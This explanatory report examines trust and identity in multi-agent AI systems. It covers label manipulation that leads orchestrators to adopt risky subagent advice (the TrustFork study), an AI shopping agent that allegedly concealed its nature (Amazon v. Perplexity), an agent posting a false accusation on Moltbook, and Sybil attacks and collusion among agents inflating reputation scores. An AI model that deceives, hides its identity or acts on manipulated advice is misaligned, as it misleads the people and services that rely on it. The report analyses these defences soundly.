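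False labels changed which subagents the orchestrator called. Across the eight systems that used OpenCode, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9 percent of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6 percent with reversed ones. With reversed tier labels, it called the risky subagent first in 33.9 percent of tasks, up from 12.3 percent. Reversing the family labels had a smaller effect on the final action, which the risky response governed in 25.3 percent of tasks, compared with 18.1 percent under true labels. Some of these differences may come from the models rather than the labels, because in the paper's paired examples the set of models changes along with the labels.

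When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let its source act in 72.0 percent of cases, averaged over the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0 to 100 percent. Often no contradiction arrived. When orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Even when they had to consult all four, 48.8 percent produced none.

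Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 kept acting on contradicted advice from subagents in 92 and 100 percent of cases, respectively, yet their runs ended with the least harm of any OpenCode system. Mao and colleagues conclude that a system can have a low harm score even if the way it makes decisions is faulty. Another possible explanation is that relying on such advice is often harmless, for example because the orchestrator follows only the safe part.

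Better information alone did not solve the problem. In OpenCode tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available 84.0 percent of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0 percent of the time. The risk still spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before any agent acted, and in 56.5 percent when it did so afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained at the end in 96.1 percent of cases.

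The researchers then tried three defences. The first replaced the labels with neutral letters. The second attested the labels, meaning that software confirmed the provider and model behind each subagent and notified the orchestrator. The third blocked every change to the files until the subagent had made a fresh check of the evidence. The table shows the harm at the end of the runs on a scale from 0 to 100.

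| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attesting the labels raised harm under all three harnesses, though by only 0.2 points under OpenClaw. Hiding them gave better results than attesting them under each one. Compared with no defence, however, hiding the labels reduced final harm only under OpenClaw and slightly increased it under the other two. The case for hiding them rests more on the other scores, such as how often the orchestrator missed a danger or stuck with a subagent after new evidence. Of the study's 24 scores, eight for each harness, hiding the labels improved 20 and attesting them improved 11.

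The required check improved six of the eight scores under OpenCode and Pi, but only two under OpenClaw, which returned far fewer safe responses to the orchestrator. The rule also relies on the subagent that is about to act to check first, and that subagent may be the risky one. Hiding labels and requiring checks both made tasks slower. Under OpenCode, the average task time rose from 153 seconds to 270 with hidden labels and to 341 with checks.

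All of the defence results come from one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, so differences of a point or two may mean nothing. The 6.5-point rise in harm under OpenCode is harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute it to attestation leaving the label in place and making it more credible, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

It also fits with what the attestation covered, which was the company behind each subagent's model but not the private instructions the subagent had received. A risky subagent running on a well-known model would pass because its label was true. The orchestrator had good reason to believe the label, but that gave it no more reason to believe the subagent's advice. Similarly, a travel assistant may know for certain which company runs a hotel agent, but the agent may still recommend whichever room pays the highest commission.

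Verifying identity still matters, because if a subagent deletes the wrong files, somebody needs to be able to find out which one it was. When TrustFork hid the labels from the orchestrator, the underlying software still tracked which model was which. It seems sensible for the harness to verify identities, record them and use them to set permissions, while the model that compares the answers is given only the answers and the evidence for them.

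This would be harder in an open market. An assistant choosing between two hotel companies has good reason to consider who they are, because an established company could lose customers or face a lawsuit. TrustFork's subagents had no reputation at stake, so its results do not show that identity information is useless, though they suggest that a model may give a familiar name too much weight.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

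In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that allegedly displayed no label. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can shop for its user. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Before suing, Amazon told Perplexity late in 2025 to stop using the Assistant to buy goods in its store. Perplexity called the demand bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

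Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke the store's terms of service and the law by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) identifies the statutes as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that Amazon had tried and failed to keep Comet out by other means before it sued.

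The case is hard because the Assistant was acting for the real account holder, who had asked it to shop and was entitled to buy things. It did not need to forge a credential or impersonate a stranger. Amazon says the Assistant failed to state that software, not the customer in person, was operating the browser.

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may shut out an outside company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. If the company continues after a written demand to stop, its access is unauthorised. Amazon also objected that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

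Disclosure also has practical benefits. A shop that cannot tell agents from customers cannot apply separate rules to agents, such as a confirmation step before a large purchase. Its records will also show only the customer, which is the problem NIST describes when agents use their principals' logins.

Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had written against something closer to breaking and entering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). It also argued that Amazon's real aim was to stifle rivals in AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Disclosure does carry that risk. A shop can use an honest label to set suitable rules for agents, but it can also use the label to turn away every agent except its own, however well the others behave. This gives agents that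 expect to be turned away a reason not to identify themselves.

On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not the customers had. About a week later, two appeals judges suspended the order.

On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The panel based its decision on who was using Amazon's computers, a question that comes before whether the use was permitted. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it held that, on the facts presented, the user "accesses" the website and the AI tool does not. In a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation, the panel pointed out that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently"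 and relies on the user's direction. Since Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers, Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA.

For the purposes of this law, the court in effect treated the Assistant's actions as the user's, much as a hotel's system treats an agent whose token names only the traveller. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as legally and technically correct, arguing that users operate the tool and Perplexity does not. But the reasoning depends on the fact that the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and acts when the user tells it to. An agent that logs in from its company's servers and shops for weeks without instructions would be harder to describe as the customer's tool.

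The ruling does not give agents a right to conceal what they are. The panel decided the case on the meaning of "access", so it did not need to decide whether Amazon could withhold authorisation from Perplexity, or whether Amazon had suffered the kind of loss that the CFAA requires (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). Claims under contract and tort law also remain open, according to Cooley. A shop can therefore use its terms of service to require that agents be identified, and sue a customer or developer who breaks that requirement. Such a claim might not succeed, and it would not help the shop detect the agent.

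FindLaw reports that Amazon asked on 18 August for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. The August decision concerned only the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. ZwillGen reported on 10 September that the case continues there.

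## Sybil attacks: one party appearing as many agents

An assistant that cannot check a hotel agent's claims about itself may rely on other agents' reports. If forty agents praise the hotel and two complain, the assistant will probably book a room. But one company may run all forty, each with its own name and a valid credential.

In a Sybil attack, one party appears as many agents. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The attack needs several identities, a single party that controls them, and a process that counts them as independent. Someone with one account can lie but cannot outnumber anybody. A company can openly run fifty customer-service agents without gaining influence. Fifty identities also give a company no extra votes in a registry that allows one vote per company. The identities can all be valid, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points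 out, and only their apparent independence is false.

Reid and colleagues use a wider definition that also covers an attacker who takes over other people's agents and acts through them. They cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a controlled minority of agents steered a debate towards the attacker's answer. This fits the three conditions, because one party controls the agents. But hijacked agents belong to different principals, so checking who owns each one would find nothing wrong.

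### A vote among twenty honest agents

Suppose a registry lets travel agents vote on whether to list a hotel's agent as reliable. Twenty honest agents vote no because they have dealt with it and found that it charges guests twice. The hotel's owner then registers 21 more agents, which all vote yes. The hotel's agent is listed as reliable by 21 votes to 20, although one party controls all the yes votes.

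If the honest agents disagree, the owner needs fewer identities. When 14 honest agents vote against the hotel and 6 vote for it, nine false votes in favor give it a majority. Requiring more than two thirds of the vote raises the number of false agents needed but doesn't prevent the attack. Even if all 20 honest agents vote against the hotel, 41 false ones can outvote them. Averages have the same weakness. If 20 honest agents each give the hotel two stars, 40 false ratings of five stars raise its average to four.

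Even if the honest agents attach a receipt for every double charge and the hotel's agents attach nothing, the result is the same, because the registry counts votes without weighing the reasons for them. Better arguments could help only by changing votes, and the hotel's agents vote as their owner tells them.

An adversary can also mislead a group by argument, using only one identity. Reid and colleagues describe research in which one persuasive adversary in a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A better-informed group might have resisted, but better information would not help in the hotel vote, where every honest agent already has the right answer and the group still chooses the wrong one.

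### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers with no information about one another can determine which identities belong to different parties. The question came from peer-to-peer systems, which kept copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single dishonest stranger could destroy it. If one stranger used a single computer to pose as all of them, the extra copies gave no protection.

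The model's assumptions favour the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, nobody can block the network, and all parties can use cryptography to communicate privately and recognise each other's keys. An honest party presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several. No two parties have a direct physical link, because such a link would identify a separate machine.

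A participant can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests, or other participants to learn that two identities belong to different parties. Douceur examines the case with no trusted authority, where only the other two sources are available.

The only direct test for a Sybil attack is to set a task that one party could not do alone. For example, a participant can send every identity a different puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check, and set a time limit. Other tasks can test storage or communication capacity. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, so an attacker with fifty times that participant's computing power can answer for fifty identities.

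The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass as one identity, then reuse the same computer to pass as another, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new pieces of the stored data. But honest participants would then have to devote most of their storage to the test for as long as it lasts.

Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers brings further problems. Suppose everyone accepts a newcomer if five accepted identities vouch for it. An attacker that gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with no more computing power than the weakest participant can get several identities accepted if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With twenty honest participants, it can present a different identity to each group of five and get all four accepted.

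Douceur concludes that a system without an authority is safe only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and each newcomer needs more identities to vouch for it than the system has dishonest parties. The proofs show how extra identities get in when a condition fails. Douceur's claim that large systems cannot meet these conditions is a judgement about practice. It seems safe for AI agents, since some parties have a laptop and others have a data centre.

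The result still allows a defence that uses an authority, and a system may depend on one without its designers thinking much about it. Douceur's example is a storage system that derived identities partly from internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A change in how computers obtain addresses could weaken such a system even if nobody altered its software. An authority also has to check whether identities belong to different parties. A certificate for a web domain shows who controls the domain, but one party can buy a thousand domains.

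Under this result, an attacker facing simultaneous tests gets only as many identities as its resources allow, and some systems can tolerate that. For example, if each dishonest party can pass as four, a system that can withstand a third of its identities being dishonest can withstand a twelfth of its parties being dishonest. Other remedies change what an attacker can gain from extra identities instead of trying to detect them.

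### When capable agents run the identities

A simple script can cast a thousand votes or post the same review under a thousand names. A more capable agent helps the attacker when someone examines the participants, but if the process only counts them, using such an agent just adds cost.

Investigators usually find coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that AI agents can evade this method because each can keep a lasting identity and memory, vary its tone and content, and adapt to the responses it receives. Human readers are unlikely to do better. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people identified AI-written text with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing.

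The same paper reports a simulated discussion in which adding 80 opposing agents raised the proportion of "against" positions by 12.5 percent on abortion and 33.2 percent on capitalism. The participants were language models, so the simulation does not show how much real people would change their positions.

Capable agents can also earn standing under each name an attacker uses. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed system for agents' shared knowledge bases, gives newcomers the lowest voting weight and lets them gain more through contributions that pass review. A simple script could hardly write such contributions, but a language-model agent could do useful work for months and then misuse its standing. An attacker might not need to wait. The paper acknowledges that new agent identities cost almost nothing, so enough newcomers can outweigh established members. If an established agent's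 vote counts for fifty newcomers' votes, 1,001 newcomers can defeat twenty established agents.

The number of agents that a party runs reveals little about its honesty. In Douceur's model an honest party has one identity, so a second identity is evidence of dishonesty. But a travel company today may have good reason to run hundreds of agents, perhaps one for each customer.

### Was Moltbook under attack?

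Moltbook, the social network on which Ash tried to post its false accusation, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned all these agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how quickly a person could register agents, and it could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person using a script.

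Reid and colleagues see these figures as some evidence of identity fabrication, but Wiz attributes the ratio mainly to how new agent networks are.

The ratio shows that there were many more identities than owners, but it does not by itself establish an attack. The average is a poor guide to how many agents any one owner had, since a few people may have registered most of them. Owners' control over their agents is also a matter of degree. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules in configuration files, but some probably leave their agents much more freedom than others.

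An owner's 88 agents would be a Sybil attack if the owner used them where Moltbook counted each agent separately, for example to vote for the same post. The site's votes and its reputation score, called karma, provided that opportunity. The registration total also gave a misleading impression of how many independent participants the site had. Many registered agents may never have taken part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts.

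The database also exposed the agents' tokens, so anyone who found them could act as any agent until Moltbook secured them on 31 January. Using a stolen token is impersonation, but one person with thousands of tokens could also have made thousands of other people's agents appear to agree. The list of owners therefore does not reliably show who controlled the agents' posts and votes during that period.

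*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) found more direct signs of coordination. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 percent of the total in the first part of the study. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Of their comments with a usable date, 99.8 percent appeared on a single day, 5 February. Their share of comments fell to 0.5 percent after Moltbook intervened.

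Li infers that one person ran all four accounts because they commented within seconds of each other. This timing does suggest a common operator, but separate scripts watching the same list of new posts might produce it too. The text of the comments was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, which suggests several operators, although Li acknowledges that one operator could have varied it deliberately.

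Even if one person ran the accounts, their influence came mostly from the number of comments and very little from the number of accounts. A single account that posted 131,399 comments would have filled almost as much of the site. A limit on comments per account would have prevented that, but it would also have given the operator a reason to create many more accounts, since their influence would then have depended mainly on how many they had.

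### Agent ratings on three blockchains

A registry with public ratings is a clearer test, because a false reviewer can directly change an agent's score. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It has one registry for agents' identities and another for ratings of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. A planned third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use at the time of the study.

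The three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service, roughly 12,000 agents in total. The study describes these agents as live or functional, but it checked only whether the file listed a service, not whether the service worked.

The other registrations are not necessarily part of an attack. Some may reserve a name for later use, and a platform may register agents for many customers. One account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. An address is an account on the blockchain, and anyone can create as many as they like.

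The ratings are easier to abuse. An agent's owner and authorised operators are not allowed to rate it, but the registry enforces this only for their known addresses. Any other address can submit a rating without showing that it ever dealt with the agent. At least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Even with scores capped at 100, one additional rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90.

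Even if every reviewer had exactly one address, the registry's ratings could still be manipulated. The registry hardly limits the size of a rating, so a single extreme value could reduce the average of the most-rated agent from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 existing ratings.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where their initial funds came from. A new address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it the first amount. The researchers identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on back to an origin. They flagged reviewers who shared an origin, including reviewers on different blockchains, and recalculated the scores without their ratings.

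| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents | Rated agents that kept any rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 84.2% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 22.1% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 13.2% |

On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents lost all their ratings. The remaining ratings count as valid in the study only because the funding test did not flag them. Nobody confirmed that they came from real customers.

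### How reliable the flags are

A shared source of funds can indicate that one party controls several addresses, but unrelated people can share a source too. An exchange's account may be the first funder of thousands of strangers who bought cryptocurrency there and withdrew it. A platform that gives new users a little currency for fees has the same effect. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. They do not report excluding exchange accounts or testing the method on reviewers with known owners, and they give no error rate.

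The behaviour of some groups makes common control more likely. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 88.9 percent of these ratings were a perfect 100, which looks like promotion.

On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, so the chain's figures depend heavily on this group. They gave a score of 70 73.2 percent of the time and submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. The ratings were almost certainly automated, but an owner trying to promote an agent would be unlikely to choose 70. The group may have been a clumsy rating service. Whatever the motive, if one party ran all 20 addresses, they distorted any average that treated them as separate reviewers.

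Among agents that still had other ratings, the effect of removing the flagged ones also differed by chain. On Ethereum, their scores fell by a median of 11 points, which fits with false praise. On Base they rose by only 0.2 points, and on BNB Smart Chain by 9.1, so flagged reviewers on that chain were often harsher than the rest. They might have been attacking competitors, but the result does not suggest widespread self-promotion.

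Payment data raise another doubt about the method's flags. On Base, the method flagged 92.6 percent of ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence of any dealing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment is not evidence of a genuine rating, since reviewers can enter whatever they like. But of the 770 ratings that declared a payment, 669 pointed to real transfers, nearly all of them to one marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings must refer to real transfers. An attacker might have paid its own agent or cited someone else's payment, but some of the reviewers might have been real customers who happened to share a funder.

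The method can also miss coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer addresses through a smart contract, a type of funder the flagging rule excludes. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The researchers found this group, one of their most convincing examples, through a separate trace.

The percentages therefore measure how many reviewers share a source of funds, and the number under common control could be considerably smaller. Whatever the exact figure, there is good reason not to rely on the ratings, because a reviewer can post one without a real transaction and for no more than a few cents. It is unclear how much harm manipulated ratings have done. The study did not try to establish whether they caused losses, and on Base the median agent with traceable payments had received only 70 cents.

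### Collusion and copies of one model

Twenty hotel owners who agree to praise one another's agents also corrupt a reputation score, but they are twenty separate parties. Reid and colleagues use the term collusion when agents of different principals converge on coordinated behaviour that the rules were meant to prevent. Tracing each agent to its principal would expose a Sybil attack but not this arrangement. However, colluders have their own interests, so one of them may demand payment, break the agreement or report it, a risk that a company running all the agents itself does not face.

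Paid reviews fall between the two. If a hotel pays forty strangers to post praise it has written, forty people post but one party decides what they say. The payments could also give the strangers' addresses a common first funder, so the method used on the blockchains cannot distinguish one person with forty addresses from one person who has hired forty others.

Agents may also agree because they run on the same model. Suppose twenty unconnected travellers each ask an assistant whether a hotel is honest. If each assistant is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, more than half of them will be right about 95 percent of the time. If all twenty run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time. Nobody has lied about who controls the assistants, and giving each traveller one vote would not help.

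*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing the number of reports from the number of independent sources of evidence behind them. In its simulation, treating every report as new evidence led to large errors in confidence. The researchers set the dependence between reports themselves, so the simulation does not show how strongly real agents depend on one another. That would be hard to measure in an open market because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation cannot observe how many of the agents it meets rely on the same models.

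## Limiting what extra identities can gain

The hotel's owner won the registry's vote by registering 21 agents against 20 honest ones. Even if a registry cannot identify which agents share an owner, it can reduce what the owner gains from them. It can require a verified person or company behind each agent, which works if someone can verify them. It can charge for each identity or review, which works if the fees exceed the value of the attack. It can measure trust along links between parties, which works if honest parties rarely trust dishonest ones. It can also stop counting identities if it has a better basis for its decisions.

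### A verified person behind each agent

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove who is responsible for an agent and which program it runs. The user first passes an identity check at an approved institution and receives a signed credential. The user's device then uses the credential to compute a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A contract on a blockchain checks the proof and opens a user account without receiving the person's name.

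The user then registers each agent under this account. An agent's identifier combines separate fingerprints of its program and settings with the user's identifier and a readable name. When the agent deals with a stranger, it proves that the face in front of the device's camera matches the user's, that its settings match the registered fingerprint, and that the registered program carried out each step of the conversation in order. The user also signs a separate credential that states what the agent may do.

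Lin and colleagues measured cost and speed but did not test the system against attacks. Producing the proofs for a three-turn conversation took about 163 seconds on an Apple M1 computer. The other party could check each proof in less than a tenth of a second.

The public list of each user's agents is the part that helps against a Sybil attack. The registry could use it to detect that all 21 votes for the hotel came from one account. It would need its own rule for handling those votes, because a user may list many agents. Proof that someone is a real person also does not show that they have no second account. Companies can hold accounts too, and one owner can set up several companies.

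*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) focuses on preventing duplicate accounts. An issuer, such as a state that already assigns tax numbers, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder uses it to join each service under a pseudonym specific to that service. Someone who tries to join twice has the same pseudonym both times, so the service can refuse the second account. Different services see different pseudonyms and cannot link them, even if they pool their records with the issuer.

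If the registry accepted one vote per pseudonym, the owner's 21 agents would share one vote and the hotel would lose by 20 to 1. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a registry that accepted five issuers might give the owner five votes, still far too few to beat 20.

The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, as was the case in 2024. Whether an AI system can break the cryptography depends on the particular scheme, and issuers may have to replace a scheme if an AI system finds a weakness in it.

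The two proposals make opposite choices about privacy. Under Binding Agent ID, anyone who connects one agent with the traveller can look up her other agents, perhaps including one that handles her medical appointments. Personhood credentials prevent this, but they also prevent a service that bans a fraudster from warning the next service. Adler and colleagues add that people need to be confident the credentials are private before they will speak freely, so sound cryptography may not be enough.

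Any such system also excludes people who cannot satisfy an issuer, for example because they lack documents. The more services require a credential, the more power its issuer has to shut someone out. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers that use different methods, such as government documents, biometrics or social connections, although an attacker can then get a credential from each one.

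Rented identities are harder to deal with. The hotel's owner could pay 21 people to lend their credentials, each a valid proof that a person exists. A face check makes lending more work because the lender has to keep turning up, but it cannot reveal who decides how the agent votes. If each lender wants 20 euros, verification makes the attack cost 420 euros but does not prevent it.

A registry also can't limit each person to one agent, because the traveller may want one agent for travel and another for her accounts. Adler and colleagues suggest limiting activity per credential instead. The traveller could then run as many agents as she liked, but they would share one vote or one daily allowance.

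### A price on each identity or review

A registration fee deters an attack if the total fee for the identities it needs exceeds the gain. Suppose being listed as reliable is worth 5,000 euros to the hotel, and the attack needs 21 agents. At 10 euros per registration, the agents cost 210 euros and the attack is profitable, but at 300 euros they cost 6,300 euros, which is more than the hotel would gain.

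But the honest agents must also pay 300 euros each, and their owners gain little from warning strangers about a hotel. If only five honest agents remained, the attacker would need just six identities, at a cost of 1,800 euros, and the attack would be profitable again. The attacker could also reuse the agents in later votes without paying again. A charge on each vote prevents this, but it discourages honest reviewers every time they have something to report.

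A rich attacker is a problem only if it also has a lot to gain. A hotel chain that expects a million euros from a false rating will pay 6,300, and a fee high enough to stop it would deter nearly everyone else. The same applies if the registry requires computing work instead of money.

Actual prices are far below these levels. On the blockchain registries that Xiong and colleagues examined, a rating cost a few cents at most. Registering an agent under Binding Agent ID would cost roughly 13 to 63 cents at the Ethereum prices that *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses for its own system. Some websites require effort instead of payment. The computer scientist Traupman describes how CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles on sign-up pages, are used to stop software from registering hundreds of accounts. Adler and colleagues consider them inadequate against capable AI.

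Fees work better against an operator who cheats, abandons the damaged name and returns under a new one. Loiseau's university lectures, *Network Economics* (2016), give an entry fee as the remedy. If a hotel can overcharge one guest by 200 euros before its reputation collapses, a 250-euro fee for a new name makes the fraud a loss. If it can cheat ten guests first, the fee has to exceed 2,000 euros.

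A deposit is easier on honest users, who lose only the use of the money while the registry holds it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* includes a version in which collateral is posted in advance to back an agent's actions. Someone must establish misconduct before the money is taken. That is feasible for a double charge, but it may be impossible to prove that a vote for a bad hotel was dishonest.

### Trust that flows along links

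A registry could also give more weight to agents that other agents trust, using a rule that turns a network of trust links into a score for each participant. Such a rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule can always prevent an attacker from using invented identities to catch up with someone who used to rank higher.

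To see why, suppose the hotel's owner copies the whole network by inventing a counterpart for every honest agent, with the same links to other invented agents. The most trusted honest agent now has a double in an identical position. A symmetric rule must give both the same score, so the owner has an agent at the top of the ranking. According to Loiseau, the result holds even if the attacker may add only one identity.

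Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the theorem concerns global reputation, where everyone sees the same scores. If the traveller's assistant instead measures trust outward from itself, the copied network doesn't help the owner, because no link leads from the assistant into it.

Suppose each link between two agents has a limit, the number of euros one would trust the other with, and the assistant pays a stranger only as much as the limits on the links connecting them allow.

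| Link from | Link to | Trust in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's assistant | Airline's agent | 500 |
| Traveller's assistant | Museum's agent | 300 |
| Airline's agent | Dishonest hotel's agent | 100 |
| Museum's agent | Dishonest hotel's agent | 50 |
| Dishonest hotel's agent | Each of 40 invented agents | 1,000 |

Every route from the assistant to an invented agent uses one of the two links into the hotel's agent. Together these links carry at most 150 euros, so the hotel and its invented agents can't receive more than that between them. The limit would be the same with 10,000 invented agents, however highly they rated one another. But the airline's agent, though honest, could raise the limit to 450 euros by carelessly increasing its trust in the hotel from 100 to 400 euros.

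The limit holds only if the invented agents have to share the 150 euros. If the assistant scores them separately, all forty score 150, because the whole flow could reach any one of them, and the total is 6,000. No invented agent scores higher than the attacker, but the total grows with the number of invented agents. Stannat and colleagues note this weakness in scores based on maximum flow.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applied the sharing rule to votes. In its system, SumUp, each vote needs a path of trust links from a trusted vote collector to the voter, and uses up one unit of capacity on every link in that path. Links close to the collector would fill up too soon, so SumUp gives them extra capacity, while each link further out gets one unit. A link from an honest user to an attacker then usually carries only one vote, however many identities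 lie behind it.

In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected more than 90 percent of honest votes. At that rate, a hotel with links from two honest agents would lose the registry's vote by about 18 to 2. If one of those links is close to the collector, more false votes get through until the collector identifies them and SumUp reduces the link's capacity. Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on the voting record of Digg, a news site, and found hundreds of suspicious articles among those marked popular. After checking a sample by hand, they judged that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

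SumUp assumes that links are hard to get because they reflect offline relationships between people. Agents may extend trust after a few successful transactions, and a capable agent can complete these under many names, so an attacker in an agent market could probably gather links more easily.

### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve (October 2026) to limit how much agents can lose to dishonest sellers. It starts from a set of agents, called TrustRoots, that they assume are honest. A buyer's agent can pay a seller only if it finds routes through the trust network with enough capacity for the whole price. A blockchain contract checks the routes, transfers the money and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can rely on the same trust while it is reserved.

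The buyer's verdict then determines what happens to the reserved capacity. A positive verdict releases it and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, equal to the price. A neutral verdict only releases it, and a buyer who gives no verdict by a deadline is treated as neutral. A negative verdict permanently removes the capacity. If the traveller's assistant pays the dishonest hotel 100 euros through the airline's agent and reports a fraud, the airline's link to the hotel falls to zero.

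New sellers can buy their first trust with a non-refundable fee. A fee of 210 euros buys 210 euros of trust, whether the hotel's owner pays it all for one agent or splits it across 21. An attacker who wants to steal more has to pay more, which avoids the main weakness of a flat fee.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the amount honest buyers have at risk at any moment cannot exceed the trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones. They also added up to 10,000 invented agents to a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk stayed within the limit, whereas it rose 10,000-fold under two simpler rules that let payments grow with the number or total value of positive ratings. Because the proof already guarantees the limit, the test mainly shows how badly the simpler rules fail.

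The more informative tests measured how many honest payments AgentValve would block. On the Ethereum network, the links could not have carried 44 of 100 sample payments by any route. With up to eight routes per payment and ten links per route, AgentValve admitted half of the payments. With the same settings, it admitted every payment on an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more links. AgentValve would therefore turn away many honest sellers in a young market, where most agents are strangers. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since admitting a payment over a single direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents.

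An attacker can also pose as a buyer and destroy trust between honest agents with false complaints. It must first pay an honest seller and rate the purchase well, which creates a link into the honest part of the network. The maximum damage depends on the route length allowed. With routes of up to six links, each euro paid to honest sellers can destroy at most five euros of trust. In the Ethereum network, the average damage peaked at 3.6 times the payments, with routes of up to eight links.

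The limit applies to losses at any one moment, so they can still add up over time. If guests do not notice a fraud before the deadline, the hotel regains its capacity and can defraud more guests. The hotel can also serve guests well for months to earn more trust before it starts cheating. A malicious buyer can keep honest buyers from using capacity by reserving it, letting the deadline pass and reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and leave them to later work.

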